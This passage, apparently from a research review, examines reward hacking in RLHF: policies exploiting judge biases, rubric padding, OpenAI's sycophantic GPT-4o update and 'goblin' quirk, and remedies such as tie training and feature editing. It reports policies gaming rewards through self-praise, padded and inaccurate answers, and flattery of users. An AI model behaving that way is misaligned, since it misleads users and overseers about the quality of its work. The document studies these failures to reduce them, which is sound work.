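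reward = ordinary judge's score + α × bonus

A second judge set the bonus to 1 if an answer had a chosen feature and 0 if it didn't. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular output format. Both judges were prompted versions of Qwen3.5-27B with no training on preference labels. The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO on either instruction-following or health questions, with α = 0.5.

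The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations. The researchers defined the start of hacking as the step by which the total reward had diverged from the ordinary score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

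| Training data | Feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Output format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Features that were more common in good answers spread early, probably because training reinforced them along with whatever made the answers good. Length may spread this way too, since it tends to accompany useful detail. But even self-praise, which was more common in poor answers, eventually became dominant.

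Policies that hacked the reward also learned less of what they should have. On a test of health questions, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias, but only 36.1 when the reward favoured self-praise. The damage didn't always show in Arena-Hard scores. The policy that learned self-praise on the instruction data scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge rewarded some of the same habits.

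The researchers also varied the bonus, α, from 0.3 to 1.0. Once hacking had begun, the feature spread at nearly the same speed regardless of the bonus. For the format bias, the feature's share among high-scoring answers took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% at every bonus size. If this holds for smaller bonuses, a judge that exaggerates a quirk and one that only reproduces it could produce similar policies in a long training run. However, even 0.3 is a large bonus, since the researchers counted an answer as successful if its ordinary score passed 0.5. Classifiers may learn much smaller bonuses from slight preferences in the labels.

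### Rubric-based rewards in 2026

Many developers now give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt, and reward the policy for meeting those criteria. The judge is usually a prompted language model rather than a classifier or an RL-trained judge, but experiments with rubrics still show how a policy learns to exploit a language model's weaknesses.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected. Under GPT-4o-mini, this share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Under gpt-oss-120b, it stayed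 between 15% and 28% without rising.

On a separate health benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended. The stronger judge therefore helped a great deal by this measure, but the rubric itself caused another problem. When the panel was given the rubric, it preferred the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the model it started from on 85.8% of prompts, but the same three models preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged without the rubric.

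On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. A policy can raise its score on such a rubric by adding material. During training, the policy's answers became much longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues present the link between the rubrics' weighting and these changes as a correlation, because they didn't retrain the policy with reweighted criteria.

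The choice of judge can also change how much a policy pads its answers, even with the same rubrics. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with five prompted judges and reported answer lengths for four of the judges.

| Judge used in training | Answers reaching 4,000 characters |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 16.3% |
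| GPT-4o-mini | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97.0% |

The judge with the most extreme result here was also the gold judge in the Meta and Yale study. In that study it scored answers without a rubric and reasoned at high effort, whereas here it reasoned little or not at all, so its preference for longer answers may have been weaker in that study. But a smaller judge that learned to reproduce its scores could also have learned that preference, and the gold scores would have counted the extra length as quality.

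Whether the extra length was padding depends partly on the test. With a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer, the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b scored 0.322 on a health benchmark, compared with 0.257 for the starting model. On a sample of the same benchmark with a limit of 1,024 tokens, it scored 0.208 and the starting model 0.266. The lower limit cut off the ends of the policy's answers, so the drop shows that it had come to need more room for its answers but doesn't prove that the longer answers were worse. A length penalty kept the answers of a policy trained with GPT-4o-mini short without lowering its score, although such penalties can shift a bias elsewhere.

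Liu, Harrington and colleagues conclude that policies learn the biases of the judges they are trained against, and that combining judges doesn't remove a bias that all of them share.

### Two episodes at OpenAI

Developers rarely publish details of the reward models behind their products, but OpenAI has described two cases in which a reward signal changed a released model in ways the company hadn't intended.

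On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

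OpenAI's tests before release had looked good. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the users who tried the update liked it. Those user trials relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to please raters would tend to do well in them. The gold judge had the same problem, but here people did the judging. OpenAI doesn't say whether a classifier, a reasoning judge or something else turned the ratings into rewards.

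The second case involves a smaller quirk, a preference for the words "goblin" and "gremlin". ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI trained its models with a reward for playful, nerdy language. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an audit of this reward, which compared answers to the same task with and without these words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward tended to score the answers with the words higher. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Again, OpenAI doesn't state what kind of reward model it used.

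The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of goblins rose by almost the same proportion in training samples without that personality. Some of the models' outputs then became supervised training data for later models. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. OpenAI notes that outputs with such habits can also end up in preference data, so the next reward model can learn a quirk that a policy picked up from an earlier one.

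## Attempts to remove the quirks

Attempts to remove a quirk also provide evidence about its cause. If changing the training data reduces bias more than changing the objective does, then the data probably matter more than the choice between a classifier and an RL-trained judge. However, this doesn't prove that the labels caused the bias, because good training data can also correct a preference the model had before it saw any labels.

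### Training on counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues ran the most direct experiment of this kind on the Qwen2.5-7B models from their matched comparison. They took ordinary preference pairs, kept the prompt and the preferred answer, and had GPT-4o write an extra rejected answer that contained a subtle error and prominently displayed a feature such as confident tone or attractive formatting. For biases that come from the surrounding text or the order of the answers, they changed those instead. GPT-4o then rechecked each example, and the researchers discarded the 11.9% in which the preferred answer no longer looked better. They call training on the remaining examples bias-aware training.

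| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Flip rate, ordinary data | Flip rate, counterexamples added |
|---|---|---|
| RL-trained judge | 20.7% | 10.8% |
| Classifier, hinge loss | 33.3% | 14.4% |
| Classifier, contrastive loss | 30.4% | 12.2% |

In this experiment, the choice of examples mattered more than how the model learned from them. With the hinge loss, training on the new counterexamples cut the classifier's flip rate by 18.9 points. Switching to the contrastive loss cut it by only two or three points, with or without them. The counterexamples also shrank the judge's lead over the classifiers from about 10–13 points to 1–4, although the judge's rate still covers twelve biases and the classifiers' rates cover nine.

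The judge's training had two stages, imitation followed by RL, and RL reduced the flip rate far more. Imitating GPT-4o's reasoning on 100 examples per bias barely changed the untrained model's flip rate, from 26.9% to 26.4%. RL alone, using GRPO on the new data, lowered it to 12.7%. The imitation stage was very short, so this is weak evidence about imitation in general.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the teacher whose reasoning the judge imitated before GRPO. The final flip rate was 10.8% with GPT-4o, 12.1% with DeepSeek-R1 and 14.1% with Gemini-2.0-Flash. A judge that first learned to give only a verdict ended at 14.3%. The researchers conclude that imitated reasoning consistently helps, but with Gemini as the teacher the benefit was only 0.2 percentage points, and skipping the first stage worked better.

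Removing the penalty for badly formatted output raised the flip rate from 10.8% to 13.6%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that without this penalty the judge tends to give a verdict without reasoning first.

These differences of two or three points may be noise. The main judge trained on one counterexample for every four ordinary pairs. Doubling that share raised the flip rate to 15.1%, and tripling it brought the rate back to 11.1%, which suggests that single runs can vary by several points.

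This remedy also has an advantage on the benchmark, which injects the same twelve kinds of bias that the new training data targeted. An older dataset called OffsetBias pairs good answers with attractive but flawed ones without targeting particular biases. Adding it reduced the hinge classifier's flip rate only from 33.3% to 29.6%.

With the counterexamples, the classifiers' scores on RM-Bench, an outside benchmark, rose by 1.4 points with the hinge loss and 3.8 with the contrastive loss, while the judge's score fell by 2.5. The judge's improvement on JudgeBiasBench therefore doesn't clearly carry over to RM-Bench. This is only a partial check, because a smaller style bonus helps on some pairs and hurts on others, which could leave the overall RM-Bench score unchanged.

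The models may also have learned to penalise the features rather than ignore them. After training on counterexamples, the judge was right on 77.4% of the altered pairs and 72.1% of the originals, and the contrastive classifier was right on 80.5% and 75.5%. Before that training, the alterations had lowered accuracy. In the new training data, a conspicuous feature usually marks the worse answer, so a model can gain accuracy by penalising it. The recent classifiers that choose concise wrong answers over padded right ones seem to have overcorrected similarly.

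### Training on ties

Tie training, which Moya and colleagues proposed along with their theory of spurious features, is less likely to overcorrect. It adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in irrelevant ways and labels a random answer in each pair as preferred. The loss function stays the same.

Suppose the classifier that picks the longer of two equally good answers with probability 0.6 is trained on a tied pair that differs in length. A label for the longer answer raises the classifier's margin by 0.4, and a label for the shorter one lowers it by 0.6. If each label is equally likely, the margin falls by 0.1 on average. This average change shrinks as the margin shrinks and reaches zero when the classifier has no preference.

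The blog post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* explains that training on ties stops reducing a preference once it is gone, while training on counterexamples continues and can turn the preference into an aversion. Counterexamples also require someone to identify the quirk first. Ties can reduce a preference that nobody has noticed, as long as some of the tied answers happen to differ in the preferred feature.

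In the simplest version of the theory, tie training shrinks the weight on a spurious feature to at most

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)σ²)

of its former size. Here α is the share of ordinary pairs in the training set, λ is the average squared difference in the feature within ordinary pairs, and σ² is the same quantity within ties. If a quarter of the pairs are ties and σ² is five times λ, the weight falls to 37.5% of its original value. Ties that differ sharply in the feature therefore do more good.

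In the hotel experiment, adding 30% ties raised accuracy on the test with reversed correlations from 64% to 77% when the tied hotels differed little in their irrelevant features, and to 87% when they differed a lot. Accuracy on data like the training set stayed at 91 to 92%. In the neural-network experiment, making a quarter of the pairs ties raised accuracy on the same kind of test from about 25% to 70%.

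*Selective Tie Learning* reduces the number of ties needed by choosing those on which the trained model has the strongest preference, because ties on which it has no preference have no effect.

Balancing average style between preferred and rejected answers is a weaker remedy. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) notes that this doesn't remove the weight style gains by correlating with content.

Tie training also depends on who decides that two answers are equal. A labeller who likes length might call a long answer equal to a slightly better short one. Training on that tie would preserve the labeller's taste by teaching the model that extra length makes up for lower quality. The blog post acknowledges a similar limit, describing tie training as a remedy for learning the wrong lesson from good labels, not for labels that are wrong. Rewriting an answer to change only its style avoids relying on the labeller's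 taste, as long as the rewrite leaves quality unchanged.

Ties with random labels would help less with an RL-trained judge. If the reward depends only on the verdict, random labels don't push the judge either way on average, whatever its current preference, just as with position on pairs of equal quality. Ties would dilute the incentive from other labels but wouldn't correct an existing preference. Rewarding the judge for well-calibrated probabilities would correct it, since the best probability to state on a tie is 50%. Neither version appears to have been tested, and the blog post lists RL with verifiable rewards as future work.

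### Reweighting pairs and editing the network

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) give the clearest evidence that data can control a classifier's style preference. They used Skywork data to train a classifier built on Google's Gemma 2 9B, then reweighted the training pairs, without adding any or changing their labels, and trained it again with the same Bradley-Terry loss.

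To choose the weights, they sampled many slightly different versions of the trained network. If, across these versions, the loss on a training pair rises and falls with the loss on a group of benchmark pairs, giving that training pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss. They estimated this effect for every training pair on the easy, normal and hard pairs in RM-Bench. From these estimates, they calculated weights that should make the classifier worse on easy pairs, where style favours the right answer, and better on hard ones.

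Averaged over five runs, accuracy on hard pairs rose from 42.4% to 56.6% and accuracy on easy pairs fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Accuracy on pairs with matching styles fell by only 1.5 points. This pattern would appear if the model gave a smaller bonus for style but could judge quality about as well as before. The weights also reduced the bias in 2- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models and, less strongly, in a Llama model, so they seem to reflect the training pairs and not just one network.

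One weakness is that the researchers tested the weights on RM-Bench, the same benchmark they derived them from. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points. A more detailed set of targets raised the overall RM-Bench score by 1.7 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

Other methods edit the classifier while it scores an answer, without retraining it. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, of which only a few are active at once. Some of these features respond to recognisable patterns, such as the asterisks that mark bold text. The method has three steps:

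1. Generate 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with formatting and one without.
2. Find the ten features that respond most strongly and consistently to the formatting.
3. Set those features to zero while the classifier reads an answer.

Across six Llama-based classifiers, this raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on RM-Bench's hard pairs, lowered it by 5.1 points on easy pairs, and changed it by about one point on pairs with matching styles. Most of the formatting features were in the network's first few layers.

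A cruder edit subtracted the average difference in internal activity between formatted and plain answers. For one Skywork classifier, this reversed the style preference: accuracy on easy pairs fell from 88.9% to 20.8%, while accuracy on hard pairs rose from 47.3% to 81.5%. The edit also damaged the classifier's judgment of quality, since accuracy on pairs with matching styles fell to 54.0%, close to chance.

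In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) find the neurons whose activity tracks length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words repeated from the prompt, and hold each one at its median value. The method edits less than 2% of the neurons and has small effects. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for one classifier and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for another. A policy trained with DPO on the second classifier's labels improved slightly on a length-controlled measure, but its answers were almost as long as before.

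A successful edit is weak evidence of where a preference came from, because an edit can suppress the preference whether the classifier learned it from the labels or inherited it from the starting model.

| Remedy | RL-trained judges | Classifier reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Training on counterexamples | Tested | Tested |
| Reward for consistent verdicts in both orders | Tested | Doesn't apply |
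| Reward for sound rationales | Tested | Doesn't apply |
| Tie training | Not tested | Tested on DPO policies and an artificial-data scorer |
| Reweighting existing pairs | Not tested | Tested |
| Editing internal features | Not tested | Tested |

Reweighting would be the easiest of these remedies to apply to an RL-trained judge, because the weights are attached to preference pairs rather than to a network. Editing features may be harder. A judge built on the same base model probably has similar formatting features, but its preference could also act through the rationale it writes.

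### When removing one quirk strengthens another

A remedy can succeed against its target and still leave the policy worse off. *Reward Bias Substitution* demonstrates this with a length penalty. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO on the scores of a Skywork-V2 classifier, using

reward = classifier's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting four times.

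| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policy became more confident, less accurate on open questions and worse at signalling which of its answers were right. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change, so that test alone would not have revealed the damage. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both to change. Tests of sycophancy showed no significant change.

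The researchers call this reward bias substitution. Suppressing one quirk shifts training pressure onto a correlated one. Suppose a reward model gives a hedging sentence 0.4 points for its length but subtracts 0.3 because it sounds less confident. A policy then gains 0.1 points by hedging. If a developer removes the length bonus, hedging lowers the reward by 0.3, and training pushes the policy to stop hedging even when it is uncertain.

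This account fits the rise in confidence and the audit's finding that recent classifiers prefer direct answers to hedged ones. But the rise in confidence is small compared with the fall in accuracy. Shorter answers may also have left the policy less room for reasoning or qualifications. The experiment shows that the penalty did harm, but how it did so is less clear.

A fixed test set can't detect substitution, because it shows how the corrected reward model scores answers collected in advance, not which new answers a policy will learn to write. In the hedging example, the correction would change the behaviour of a policy that often hedges but not of one that never does. The reward model and its test scores would be the same in both cases.

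The researchers prove a general version of this point. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction, test set and true standard of quality, but different starting policies. In one case, the correction succeeds. In the other three, it succeeds but introduces a new bias, replaces one bias with another, or removes something useful. Every score computed on the test set is identical in all four cases, even if it uses the true quality of every answer.

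What does work is to optimise a policy against the reward model before and after the correction and compare the answers. A full RL run isn't always necessary, since best-of-n sampling can provide a cheaper test. The comparison has to measure both quality and the other quirks:

| Quality of the policy's answers | Other quirks unchanged | Another quirk changed |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Success | Success with a new bias |
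| Same | No useful effect | Substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The researchers recommend using at least two starting policies from different model families and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Even then, the test can rule out substitution only among the features it measures. The test also needs a trustworthy measure of quality, which was the weak point in the gold-judge study.

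None of the 30 published mitigation papers that the researchers surveyed reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. Quality fell in at least one setting in five of them, counting the researchers' own re-tests. Another twelve showed that policies improved but didn't report changes in the other quirks. The remaining thirteen didn't measure whether a policy improved. No paper measured the policy's confidence, even though a length penalty is likely to discourage hedging.

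Researchers re-tested a published correction that estimates the effect of length by regression and subtracts it from the score. When they pooled answers to different prompts, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy's drafts are compared with other answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the correction left the four strongest reward models favouring shorter answers. In three of them, this preference was stronger than the original length preference, whichever direction that had been. For one reward model, the correction lowered the accuracy of the highest-scoring answers on a set of maths problems by 3.6 points.

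Shinoda and colleagues found a similar reversal when they applied the same correction to one of their classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on RM-Bench's easy pairs and rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on the hard pairs. The overall score stayed at 71.3%.

The same limitation applies to bias-aware training, because Zhou and colleagues tested their judges and classifiers only on fixed sets of answers and trained no policies against them. The lower flip rates show that the models resist the twelve biases in those answers, but a policy could still find other features that the models wrongly reward.
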